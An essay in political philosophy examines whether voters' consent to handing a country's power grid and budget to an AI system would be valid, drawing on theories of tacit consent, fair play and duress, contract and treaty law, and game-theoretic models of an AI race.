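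Handing over decisions in small steps lets the public see how the system performs, at least for the grid. A supporter could argue that this is better than a single ballot because it also gives people many chances to stop the system. But people can use those chances only if someone tells them what the steps add up to. A law could require this by naming in advance a point that the company may not pass without a vote, such as when engineers lose the power to refuse an order.

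Without such a rule, people will probably get used to the system. Hume describes how the subjects of a family that takes the throne by force obey at first out of fear and necessity, but over time come to see the usurpers as lawful rulers. They then obey willingly, but only because they think the king already has a right to rule, so their willingness can't be what gave him that right. A public that had grown up with an AI-run grid might feel the same way about it. Their acceptance might keep the grid running very smoothly, but it would not be consent.

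### A billion users and a worried public

More than a billion people now use AI, and supporters of a handover could cite this as proof of public support. Opponents could cite the AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control.

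The two figures are compatible. One covers users worldwide and the other covers American adults. Even within one group, people can use something every day and still think there is too much of it, as some drivers do about cars.

Neither figure measures consent. The number of users shows how many people found the products worth using, given the alternatives they had. The poll shows what people thought about the pace of development and the government's priorities, but nobody who answered it was giving or refusing permission. If next year's poll found that 64 per cent wanted AI to develop faster, the government would not gain a right to hand control of the grid to AI. Likewise, opponents can't treat this year's poll as a refusal. Someone could also think that AI is developing too fast and still want it to balance the grid, as long as engineers could switch it off.

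Still, eight in ten people in the poll said that keeping AI under human control is very important, so it would be rash to assume that people who use AI without complaining are happy to give up that control.

### What users might owe

*Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) defends the idea that people consent to a state by living in it. Some of the argument could help the government that wants to skip the ballot, because Puryear holds that people can consent without meaning to, and even without realising it, as long as they should have realised. Puryear once walked into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign saying that anyone who entered was consenting to a search. Puryear only wanted to get into town, but had still consented to the search. Or suppose a host announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who hears this and then loses track of time still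 has to pay.

Puryear also answers Hume's ship example with one of Locke's, in which a man wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He can't leave, but he stays willingly. Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies are in a similar position, and guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans would like to leave the country but can't. Many people who use AI could say the same, since they would keep using it even if it were easy to stop.

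This is a good answer to the complaint that people have no way out. But the visitor to Barbados consents because of the sign, and the guest because of the announcement. Puryear accepts that without the sign a visitor could fairly object to being searched. A country has no such sign at the border, but Puryear says it doesn't need one, because people who travel abroad know they are submitting to the local law. But travellers know only that the local police can arrest them, and they can know that without having agreed to it. The case is weaker still for AI, because there is no general understanding that people who use a chatbot submit to being governed by one.

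In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) abandons residence as a sign of consent and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This definition may suit an established government, which people know they can oppose, but in a gradual handover of decisions to AI, they may never see a proposal to dissent from.

A better defence is that everyday use can create an obligation without being consent. According to the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed and Rawls developed, people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe it to the others to do their share. Simmons gives the example of a neighbourhood with polluted water, where a majority votes to dig a well. One resident, also called Jones, angrily refuses to take part, then sneaks out every night to take water. Jones has not consented, and would not have even if he had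 taken the water in daylight while shouting that the scheme was stupid, but he still owes his neighbours a share of the work.

Suppose an AI-run grid avoids blackouts because millions of households turn down their heating on request. A family that enjoys the steady supply but still heats its sauna at six every evening seems to be cheating its neighbours, whether or not it ever agreed to the scheme.

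Robert Nozick rejected the principle of fair play, which says that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share. In his example, the residents of a street take turns entertaining everyone over a public address system, and you have sometimes opened your window to listen. When your turn comes after 138 days, Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take it. Simmons agrees about this case but keeps the principle, because you only received the entertainment, whereas Jones, in Simmons's own example, went out and took water from his neighbours' well. Some benefits, such as police patrols, are almost impossible to avoid. Simmons holds that people accept these only if they take them willingly, think them worth what they must contribute in return, and understand that they come from other people's cooperation.

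This is a strict test, and many residents of the AI-run country would fail it. Simmons imagines a man called Willie who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but would rather have an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. His neighbours call him a free rider, but Simmons says he owes them nothing. Someone who would accept a few more blackouts to keep people in charge of the grid is in the same position.

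Fair play can't supply what the government needs, even if Simmons lets Willie off too easily, as many readers will think. Jones owes his neighbours some digging or some money, but that doesn't give them a right to run his household. The family with the sauna should turn it off at six because its neighbours are going without, and this would be true even if the request came from an engineer or a notice on a lamp post. The family's duty is to the neighbours, and it gives the AI system no right to run the grid, let alone the budget.

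## When pressure makes a yes invalid

Even when a government holds the planning ballot, voters may say yes only because someone would penalize them for saying no. This kind of pressure is called duress. If a hairdresser threatens you with scissors until you agree to a haircut, cutting your hair still wrongs you, even though you agreed.

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, uses two cases about a nightclub in financial trouble to reject the obvious explanation that a threat invalidates consent by making the choice too hard to be voluntary. In Boycott, a customer demands entry to the VIP area and says they will stop coming if refused, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In Slander, the customer makes the same demand but says they will spread false rumours if refused, which would also cost $1,000. The owner gives in both times.

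The owner faces the same loss and chooses just as deliberately in both cases. But the consent is valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander, because customers are free to take their money elsewhere but not to spread lies about the club.

Fortunately, a hard choice doesn't void consent. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, cite the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's point that people with cancer want to be able to authorise chemotherapy. If desperate circumstances made consent invalid, the people who most needed help could not agree to it. So the failing planning system does not by itself invalidate a yes vote in the planning ballot, although a bad fallback can cause other problems.

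Pressure can also invalidate consent when no one means to manipulate the person consenting. In Dougherty's simplest case, Threat, Bully will smash Victim's glasses unless Victim agrees to a pinch. In Warning, Angry knows that they will lose control and smash the glasses if Victim refuses, and says so out of concern for Victim. In Reputation, Menace makes no threat, but a trustworthy person tells Fearful that Menace smashes the glasses of people who refuse. In all three cases, the person agrees to the pinch to save their glasses and the consent is invalid, though only Bully is clearly using the danger to get it. A company with a reputation for cutting off customers who opposed it could put voters under duress even if it said nothing during the campaign.

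### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty's own explanation starts from what Victim could say to Bully afterwards. Victim complains about the pinch, and Bully replies that Victim agreed to it. Victim can answer that Bully got the agreement by wronging them, so Bully can't use it as a defence. Dougherty generalises this into the Complaint Principle. When X consents to Y's doing something, the consent is invalid, unless a particular exception applies, if:

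1. X consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on X's refusal.
2. X has a legitimate complaint against someone's making the penalty depend on X's refusal.
3. The complaint is about how the penalty changes X's incentives for refusing.

A penalty for saying no invalidates a yes only if it affects the decision. Suppose you have decided to let your sister use your spare room, and someone then threatens to punish you if you change your mind. If you never meant to change it, your consent is still valid.

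Dougherty defines a complaint as a ground for saying that someone has wronged you. Usually the penalty for refusing would violate your rights, but you can have a complaint even when it wouldn't. In Distant Bomb, a terrorist will blow up a city centre unless a farmer agrees to be pinched. The explosion would not violate the farmer's own rights, but the farmer can still object to having other people's lives depend on the answer. In a blackmail case, someone threatens to send a politician's racist email to the press unless the politician undresses for them. Publishing the email would be permissible, even useful, but it is wrong to use it to get the politician to undress.

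Condition 3 excludes wrongs that have nothing to do with the pressure. If the customer in Boycott had once promised never to threaten the owner in this way, the owner could complain about the broken promise, but the consent would still be valid.

Dougherty thinks the penalty need not be severe to make consent invalid, as long as it produced the consent. Others would also require that the person could not reasonably have resisted it. Dougherty's view seems right when the person who made the threat is also the one who benefits. A mugger who gets a pound out of you with a feeble threat has no more right to it than one who used a knife.

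The principle depends on a separate account of which threats wrong people, as Dougherty acknowledges. It explains why Slander differs from Boycott once we know that spreading lies is wrong and staying away is not. When people disagree about what the threatener is entitled to do, they will also disagree about whether the consent is valid.

### When someone else applies the pressure

Sometimes the threat comes from a third party rather than from the consent-receiver, the party that a yes permits to act. In the Crockery Dilemma, Bully will smash Victim's vase unless Bystander smashes Victim's teapot. Bystander can't stop Bully. Victim would rather lose the teapot and asks Bystander to smash it. Dougherty thinks Bystander does not wrong Victim by doing so, which means the consent must be valid even though Victim gave it under duress.

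Third-Party Acquiescence looks similar, but the verdict is the opposite. Bully will smash Victim's glasses unless Victim asks Stranger to pinch Victim. The request alone saves the glasses, whether or not Stranger pinches Victim. Victim asks, but Stranger knows all this and would wrong Victim by doing so.

To separate these cases, Dougherty adds an exception to the Complaint Principle, which he calls the Authorization Principle. If X sincerely authorises Y to do something as an extension of X's own agency, in circumstances beyond Y's control, then Y has X's valid consent. A request is sincere if the person making it really wants it carried out, given the options available. Victim really wants Bystander to break the teapot, because that will save the vase, but does not want Stranger's pinch at all.

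The exception doesn't apply to someone who is making the threat. Bully could drop the threat, and Victim would choose that if Victim could control what Bully did.

Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) object in *Consenting Under Coercion* that Dougherty gives sincere requests an importance they don't have elsewhere. If Joan asks to come in and Andrew coldly replies, "If you must", he makes clear that he doesn't want her there, but she may still enter. It is unclear why consent should need a genuine wish only when a third party is making threats.

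They propose instead that consent under severe coercion is at most partially valid. It weakens the other person's duty without removing it, so that person may go ahead only with a further strong reason. Victim's request gives Bystander such a reason. If Victim said, "Smash it if you want, I don't care either way", Bystander would have no good reason to smash the teapot and should leave it alone. In Third-Party Acquiescence, Stranger has no reason to go ahead either, because the request has already saved the glasses.

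The two views agree about most of these cases but describe them differently. Bajaj and Tomlin hold that Bystander does the right thing and still wrongs Victim. They argue mainly from cases where a killer forces someone to have sex with a third person, who knows of the threat and goes ahead to save the victim's life. They think the third person's act could be permissible if the victim agreed, but that it would be an insulting mistake to call the sex fully consensual.

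That is persuasive about coerced sex but less so about teapots. If Victim has thought it over and begged Bystander to hurry, it's odd to say Bystander owes an apology. Partial validity is also hard to apply to authority, since a grid operator either has to carry out the AI system's orders or doesn't. Perhaps a partially valid yes could authorise only orders that have a strong reason of their own, such as an emergency power cut to keep hospitals running. It would not justify leaving the system in charge of the budget after the emergency.

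### Hobbes on fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that promises people make out of fear are binding where there is no government. Even under a government, someone who promises a thief money to spare their life has to pay, unless the law releases them. Hobbes saw this as an ordinary exchange of money for life. He also thought that fear was compatible with freedom. In his example, a man who throws his goods overboard because he is afraid the ship will sink does so willingly, and could have refused.

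Hobbes argued that fear does not void an agreement, because if it did, no government could rest on consent. He held that people either set up a government because they fear each other or submit to a conqueror because they fear him.

Boycott and Slander show that this is only partly right. Fear alone does not void consent, as the sailor's decision shows, because a storm wrongs nobody. But Hobbes treats the thief's threat like the storm, even though the thief has no right to make it.

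Rejecting Hobbes's view of thieves would not invalidate every government that began in fear. If frightened neighbours choose a ruler to protect them from each other, the ruler need not be the source of the danger, and the neighbours want the ruler to take charge. Dougherty's Authorization Principle could make their consent valid, but not the consent of people who submit to a conqueror because he promises to stop killing them if they do. Whether a government may rely on its voters' fear of a rival country is a separate problem, partly because the rival may not be threatening anyone.

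### Penalties that may never come

Voters seldom know exactly what will happen if they refuse. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty, 2020) extends the theory to people who fear a penalty without being sure of it. Under the Subjective Principle, consent is invalid if the person thinks there is some chance of a penalty for refusing, the penalty would be illegitimate, and this belief causes them to consent. For example, if you agree to dance at gunpoint because you think the gun might be loaded, your consent is invalid even if the gun is empty.

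The principle also covers deliberate vagueness. Someone who hints at a penalty can deny having made a threat and decide later whether to impose the penalty. The victim can't work out the risk and may give in to be safe.

People's beliefs about a penalty matter, but they don't determine whether the penalty is legitimate. If a coach is entitled to make a player choose between taking a steroids test and leaving the team, the player's consent to the test is valid, even if the player sincerely believes the coach has no such power. Likewise, voters' outrage at a lawful and reasonable business decision does not turn it into duress.

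Dougherty accepts the surprising result that fear can invalidate consent even when the person receiving the consent did nothing to cause the fear. In one case, Leo asks to borrow a breadmaker from Ally, a new roommate. Ally agrees by email, explaining that a previous roommate resorted to bullying when Ally refused a request. Leo has always behaved well and can't now reach Ally to offer reassurance, but Dougherty thinks Leo still lacks valid consent. Dougherty would say the same if the person receiving consent had no way of knowing about the fear, though that person would then not be to blame for acting on the consent.

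That is bearable for a breadmaker but much harder to accept for a referendum, where some voters will always have unfounded fears about what the winning or losing side might do. If enough of them voted out of such fears, a well-behaved government would have no valid mandate and might have no way to get one. Dougherty has "no strong objection" to counting only fears supported by evidence, but rejects that rule because someone who can see that a person is terrified of them shouldn't take advantage of it. As a compromise, a referendum could count a fear if it is reasonable, or if the party seeking consent knows about it and could easily dispel it.

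### Threats, offers and baselines

We threaten people when we tell them that refusing will make things worse, and we make them an offer when we tell them that agreeing will make things better. To distinguish the two, we need a point of comparison for "worse" and "better", which philosophers call the baseline.

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) takes the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day says he won't if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick tends to use the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

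Dougherty reports that Wertheimer, writing about sexual consent, instead considers a proposal coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be and it's reasonable for them to give in.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal in the planning ballot. Suppose the company that would supply the AI system already runs the software that dispatches the country's ambulances. A month before the vote, it says it will withdraw the software if voters refuse the handover. Its contract ends in December, but it has renewed every year for ten years, and nobody else could take over before spring.

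| Baseline | Would withdrawal leave the public worse off than the baseline? | What the company is making |
|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | Yes, because it always renews | A threat |
| What the contract entitles the public to | No, because the contract is over | An offer to renew |
| What the company morally owes the public | Yes until the spring, if it owes people time to find a replacement | A threat until the spring and an offer after that |

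What normally happens is a poor guide to whether consent is valid. The customer in Boycott normally comes to the club, so staying away would leave the owner worse off than usual, yet the owner's consent is still valid. The contract is too narrow a baseline, since people can owe each other things that aren't in any contract. The right baseline is what the company morally owes, but it is also the one people disagree about most. One voter may think that a firm that ambulances depend on has to keep them running for as long as it takes, while another may think that the government should have found a second supplier.

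### What contract courts require

Judges have had to draw this line because a person who signs a contract under duress can usually cancel it. Kiener and Patterson describe a three-part test that American courts use. The other side must have made a threat or done something similar, the threat or act must have been improper, and it must have left the victim no reasonable alternative. By this test, the person in Hobbes's example who promises a thief money would not have to pay.

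In the Privy Council's *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), a case from Hong Kong, the victim did have alternatives. The Pao family had agreed to sell a company that owned an unfinished building to Fu Chip, an investment company controlled by Lau Yiu Long and his brother. Fu Chip would pay in its own shares, valued at $2.50 each, and the Paos promised to keep 60 per cent of them for a year. Lau agreed to buy those shares back at that price at the end of the year. This protected the Paos if the share price fell but gave Lau the profit if it rose.

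When the Paos realised what they had given away, they refused to complete the sale unless Lau replaced the deal with a simple guarantee against a fall in the share price. Fu Chip could have sued them, and Lau knew they had no defence. But Fu Chip had only just gone public, and Lau was afraid that investors would lose confidence if the purchase fell through. He took legal advice and signed. A year later the shares were worth 36 cents, and Lau argued that he had signed under duress.

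The judges held him to the guarantee. They thought he had been under commercial pressure, but that nobody had coerced his will. To decide this, they considered whether he had an alternative, whether he had protested, whether he had independent advice and whether he later tried to get out of the contract.

Dougherty's principle seems to give the opposite answer, since the Paos had no right to break the contract and Lau signed because they threatened to. Unlike the courts, Dougherty doesn't require the victim to have lacked a way out. Courts have a reason to require this, since they want people to use the remedies they already have rather than sign and sue later. But that reason is about running a legal system, and the Paos may still have wronged Lau.

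*The Travails of Duress*, in a maritime and commercial law journal, calls the phrase about coercing the will "plausible-sounding but inscrutable" and argues that it merely hides the judges' discretion. Kiener and Patterson add that even someone at gunpoint weighs the options and makes a choice. They think validity depends on whether the person applying the pressure has lost the standing to rely on the agreement, much as a police officer can't rely on a confession obtained by torture.

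Threatening to break the law usually counts as illegitimate pressure, according to *Commercial negotiations or illegitimate pressure*. Threatening to do something lawful is harder to assess. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was an agency that sold almost nothing but plane tickets to and from Pakistan, and the airline operated all the flights. The airline could end their contract with a month's notice (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2021). After a dispute about commission, it used that power to make the agency give up its claims. The High Court found duress, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency.

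The judges accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but only rarely. Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, found two situations in which English courts had recognised it. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime by the victim or the victim's close relative to get something for themselves. In the other, someone who has exposed themselves to a legal claim by the victim uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the victim into having to drop it.

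His examples include the owners of a ship, the Cenk K, who broke their contract to carry scrap metal to China by hiring the ship out to someone else. They promised a replacement and full compensation, so the customers did not look for another vessel. When it was too late to find one, the owners refused to provide the replacement unless the customers gave up their claims for the delay. The airline had done nothing like this. Lord Hodge thought the agency would have lost even if the airline had known it had no good claim to what it demanded, because English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against using superior bargaining power.

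*Times Travel* concerned commercial bargaining, and the majority wanted businesses to be able to rely on their contracts. Kiener and Patterson argue that the standard should depend on the relationship and protect consumers much more than experienced companies, because consumers often can't negotiate or afford to sue. Voters are more like consumers, since they can't ask the AI company for better terms or take it to court before polling day.

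Kiener and Patterson also think that courts shouldn't always require the victim to have lacked a reasonable alternative. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a part to complete a government contract, and its regular supplier suddenly demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so refusing would be reasonable, but they still regard the demand as coercive. This is less obvious than they suggest. If the supplier had never agreed to sell at the old price, it might just be charging what a desperate customer will pay, so this example also needs a baseline for judging the demand.

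### The supplier's threat

The company's announcement about the ambulance software makes a good test, because small changes to the facts reverse the verdict.

Suppose first that the contract still has three years to run. The company is threatening to break it, and voters who say yes to keep the ambulances running do not give the company valid consent. Voters who never expect to need an ambulance also have a complaint, for the same reason as the farmer in Distant Bomb. A court would probably agree. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), which Kiener and Patterson discuss, a supplier got higher prices by threatening to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract. New York's highest court found duress because the customer had no reasonable alternative. The result might be different for the planning ballot if the company supplied only the ticketing software for museums,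 since the government could sue and the museums could use paper tickets in the meantime. Under Dougherty's principle, the consent would still be invalid if the threat produced it.

Suppose the contract again ends in December, but three other firms are ready to take over. The company explains that it will close its ambulance business unless it can share staff and computers with the new planning system. This case is like Boycott. Voters may be annoyed, but the company has a good reason to link the ambulance service to the planning system, and nobody is entitled to its services forever.

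The yes would be invalid again if there were no other firms and the company had persuaded the ambulance service to scrap its old system by promising to support the new one whatever happened in the referendum. The contract would still end in December, but the company would be exploiting a dependence it had created, as the owners of the Cenk K did.

The hardest case is a company that has broken no promise, could be replaced by other firms, and would profit from the ambulance contract however people vote, but says it won't work for a country that turns it down. Few people would call a vote invalid because a carmaker warned that it would close a factory if the country left a trade bloc, since leaving would raise the factory's costs. The AI company has no such reason to withdraw. It is using its freedom to stop providing the ambulance service as leverage to gain authority over the budget, which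 is closer to blackmail. *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes Lord Atkin's 1937 remark that what a blackmailer has to justify "is not the threat, but the demand". A company may ask voters for authority over the budget, but it is hard to see what could justify making that a condition of providing an ambulance service. Voters' complaint about this pressure seems legitimate, though an English court might well treat the same conduct between two businesses as hard bargaining.

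The verdict can also depend on who would gain the authority. Suppose a public agency would run the planning system using another firm's technology, and the ambulance company wants the handover because it owns shares in that firm. The ambulance company will withdraw its software unless the new system actually takes control of the grid, and the government can't stop it. Voters who would rather have the handover than lose the ambulances sincerely want the agency to go ahead. On Dougherty's view, their consent to the agency is valid, as in the Crockery Dilemma, but on Bajaj and Tomlin's view it is partially valid at most.

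If a yes result alone would satisfy the company, because the news would raise its share price, voters can save the ambulances without any handover. The agency must then not treat their votes as permission. Their consent to the agency would also be invalid if the government could have kept the software running with a court order and chose not to, because the threat would then have been within the government's control.

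Finally, the company might say only that it "could not guarantee" support after a no vote. Under the Subjective Principle, this can invalidate consent just as an open threat can, if withdrawing the software would be illegitimate. The company could solve this by signing a binding promise to keep the software running for two years whatever the result, as long as voters heard about the promise before voting and believed it.

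All these verdicts assume that the threat caused the consent, which is harder to establish for a country than for one person. Dougherty's principles are about individuals, but in a referendum some people vote yes because of the threat and others would have done so anyway. If yes wins by 58 per cent to 42 and the threat moved three voters in a hundred from no to yes, yes would have won without it. It seems reasonable to ask whether the result depended on the threat, but with a secret ballot nobody can be certain, and estimates would be useless in a close vote.

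The company should not get the benefit of that doubt. Ferzan (2018), in *Consent and Coercion*, distinguishes a choice too constrained to count from a wrong by the coercer, and argues that the wrong can prevent the coercer from relying on consent even when the other person chose freely enough. On that view, a company that threatened the ambulances could not claim authority from the vote even if it proved that yes would have won anyway. Another operator that had threatened nobody might still be able to claim that authority.

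## Consent given for fear of falling behind rivals

Suppose the government in the planning ballot warns voters that a rival country has already given an AI system binding authority over its budget and power grid. Nobody has threatened the voters, and the ambulances will keep running whatever the result. Some people who dislike the idea of a handover might still vote yes because falling behind seems worse to them.

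Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Our rivals will hand these decisions to AI whatever we do.
2. If they do and we don't, we will be worse off than if we had done the same.
3. So we should hand the decisions over too.

Neither premise is about whether AI would govern well, so someone who expected it to govern badly everywhere could still accept the argument if they thought being left behind was worse.

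In 2026 people mostly cite the fear of falling behind rivals in arguments about building AI, not about letting it govern. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, report that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American AI companies and officials use against binding regulation. They think Washington and Beijing each fear that holding back would give the other a strategic advantage.

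The companies also fear falling behind each other. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk responded, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the race would go on even if the chief executives agreed, because the two governments would still fear each other.

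The second premise is harder to defend for the planning ballot than for building AI, because a rival's well-run grid doesn't cause blackouts elsewhere. Falling behind would matter if cheap electricity let the rival's factories take the country's export orders, or if better budgeting let it rearm faster, but the government would have to show that this would happen.

Even if both premises are true, a vote count doesn't distinguish people who vote yes for this reason from people who would want AI to decide whatever rivals did. A voter who hopes that neither country will let AI run its budget may vote yes because she expects the rival to do it, though she would otherwise vote no. Her neighbour may also vote yes, because he would like AI to run the budget even if no other country tried it.

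### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's main claim is that the AI race is a stag hunt, a situation game theorists named after a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so one goes after a hare only if they stop trusting the others.

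*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, instead models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

The table illustrates the difference with invented payoffs for our country. In the planning ballot, racing means handing the budget and grid to AI, and holding back means keeping people in charge of them. The rival faces the same choice.

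| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to us on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is more than two thirds. If we think the chance is a half, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so we race. If the rival reasons the same way, both countries race and get 2, when they could have had 4 by both holding back.

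If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however likely the rival is to hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival no longer helps, because even if we were certain that it would hold back, we would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too.

The dispute is over whether a country would rather lead alone or hold back together with its rival. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the country in front. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, on the personal website act65, makes a similar point about the risk of losing control of an AI system. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to a country that keeps control of its system and nothing to one that doesn't. With a 60 per cent chance of keeping control, racing alone is worth 3 on average, as in the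 stag hunt. With a 90 per cent chance, it is worth 4.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with the same aims could therefore be playing different games because one is more confident that its engineers can keep control.

The answer may also differ between building AI and handing decisions to it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs 1, and that a country which builds them alone can take 2 from its opponent. A country that builds alone gains 1, and its opponent loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each country therefore does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Given a few assumptions, using the weapons is more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, because the other side can retaliate. Similarly, two countries might be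 unable to stop themselves from building powerful AI systems, yet both prefer not to let those systems decide the national budget.

The government's warning matters a great deal in either game. If the rival has already handed decisions to AI and can't reverse that, there is no chance it will hold back, and voting yes gives a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If the rival could reverse it, voters would need to know whether it would do so in return for a no vote.

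In the stag hunt, every voter could say yes while wishing that neither country would hand any decisions to AI. The result would show how little they trusted the rival, and a government would be wrong to call it public enthusiasm for AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, voters want to hand over decisions if the rival doesn't, but possibly only to get ahead of it.

A reluctant yes can still be valid, like a cancer patient's consent to chemotherapy.

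### Who the public can complain against

According to the Complaint Principle, pressure invalidates consent when someone wrongs people by attaching a penalty to their refusal. When the pressure comes from a race with rivals, it isn't obvious who has wronged them in this way.

The rival country may have done nothing wrong. If it lets AI run its grid to reduce blackouts, it is not penalising another country's voters, even if its exports become cheaper as a result. It is free to do this, just as the nightclub customer is free to spend their money elsewhere. If the rival instead threatens to seize a border province unless the country adopts the rival's planning system, the voters have an obvious complaint. But when a rival's threats drive voters to give power to their own government, their complaint against the rival doesn't settle whether their government may rely on their consent.

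The consent-receiver may also have helped to create the race. Suppose the company that wants to supply the planning system told each country last year that the other was about to sign a contract, when neither was. Both governments panicked, the rival signed, and the company now pays for advertisements about the rival's head start. The company can't rely on consent it got by frightening people with a lie. Or suppose the rival offered a mutual ban on handovers, with inspectors, and the government secretly turned it down. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent under pressure from someone else is valid if the choice includes every option the consent-receiver has a duty to offer and excludes any autonomy-reducing option it has a duty not to offer. A government plausibly has a duty to pursue a workable ban, or at least to tell voters about it. If so, the voters'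 consent would fail Gerver's test.

Sometimes no single country is responsible for the pressure to keep up with rivals. For example, five countries might each keep people in charge of their budgets if they could be sure the other four would too. Without that assurance, all five are about to hand those decisions to AI, though none has lied to or threatened another. Dougherty deliberately leaves open whether structural pressure of this sort can invalidate consent. He suggests asking which parts of their social environment people have to accept when they consent, and which they can still complain about.

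Philosophers disagree about whether pressure that nobody applies counts as coercion, partly because the word has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* distinguishes a technique that people use on others from a kind of reason that people have for acting. The voters in the five countries may have such a reason even though nobody has used the technique on them. *Employment, Coercion, and Voting* gives the example of Sally, who dislikes her job but can't find one she would like. Some people call this situational coercion, while others insist that coercion requires a coercer. The essay holds that Sally does consent to her job.

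Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, describes a long-running argument over whether unfair background conditions make the offers that workers and women receive coercive. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) considers people whose preferences formed under outside influence. According to the post, it is natural to think that such influences weaken consent when they are strong, social and the result of injustice, but difficult to explain why all three features should matter.

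Pressure from the race is certainly strong and social. Whether it is unjust depends on what the five governments could have done. In a sense no one created the race, but the governments could have met to negotiate. If none of them ever proposed a joint ban, each country's voters can complain that their own government didn't try. That complaint seems too weak to invalidate their consent if the proposal would certainly have failed. It is much stronger if the other four governments had said publicly that they would agree.

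### Why treaty law stops at force

Countries also make agreements under pressure, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has two articles on when that pressure invalidates them. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative through acts or threats against that person. Article 52 voids any treaty obtained through the threat or use of force "in violation of the principles of international law" in the UN Charter.

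Before the First World War, a treaty was valid even if a state had been coerced into it. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen 2025) explains that lawyers thought peace depended on this rule. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui argued that if a losing side couldn't make a binding agreement, its enemy would have no reason to negotiate and would fight on until it had destroyed the loser. Opinion changed after states renounced war in the Paris pact of 1928. Japan then seized Manchuria, and in 1938 Germany obtained part of Czechoslovakia through the Munich Agreement, which made it much harder to believe that a weak country could make itself safe by giving in.

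The drafters disagreed about economic pressure. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 827th meeting* (1966) describes their January debate. The Spanish lawyer Antonio de Luna could see no difference between threatening a country with an atomic bomb and threatening to starve its people. Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq wanted the article to condemn coercion in all its forms. Alfred Verdross, an Austrian, opposed economic pressure "as a national of a small State" but thought it difficult to define.

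The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* recognize coercion of a state as a ground for invalidating a treaty only when it involves force. The commentary records that some jurists feared states would escape their treaties by making unfounded claims of coercion. The commission thought that an article limited to force would be no easier to abuse than other grounds for invalidity. Another advantage of this limit was that the UN Charter already prohibited force.

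Governments reopened the argument at the conference that adopted the convention. Ding (2026), in *Unequal Treaties Revisited*, reports that nineteen states proposed adding economic and political pressure to the article, then withdrew the proposal. According to Rasmussen, the Soviet bloc and the Global South wanted the wider rule, while the industrialised democracies mostly opposed it. As a compromise, the conference passed a separate, non-binding declaration condemning "pressure in any form, whether military, political, or economic" (United Nations, 1969). The vote was 102 to none, with four abstentions.

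In October 2025 the United States announced trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia. According to Ding, the agreements would spare the two countries' exports from American restrictions if they applied US-aligned tariffs to Chinese goods. Cambodia also promised not to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization, and got almost nothing similar in return. Ding calls the agreements coercive, but most lawyers think Article 52 doesn't cover this kind of economic pressure.

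The drafters did not decide that economic pressure leaves consent free, and the conference's own declaration implies the opposite. Their rule therefore doesn't rule out treating a yes in the planning ballot as invalid because of economic fear. They limited it to cases where they could agree that a wrong had occurred and where a rule seemed hard to abuse. Those reasons are weaker inside a country, because its courts can examine evidence about a campaign and it doesn't depend on thousands of old referendums the way states depend on old treaties. A national court would still face Verdross's problem of distinguishing economic pressure from ordinary competition.

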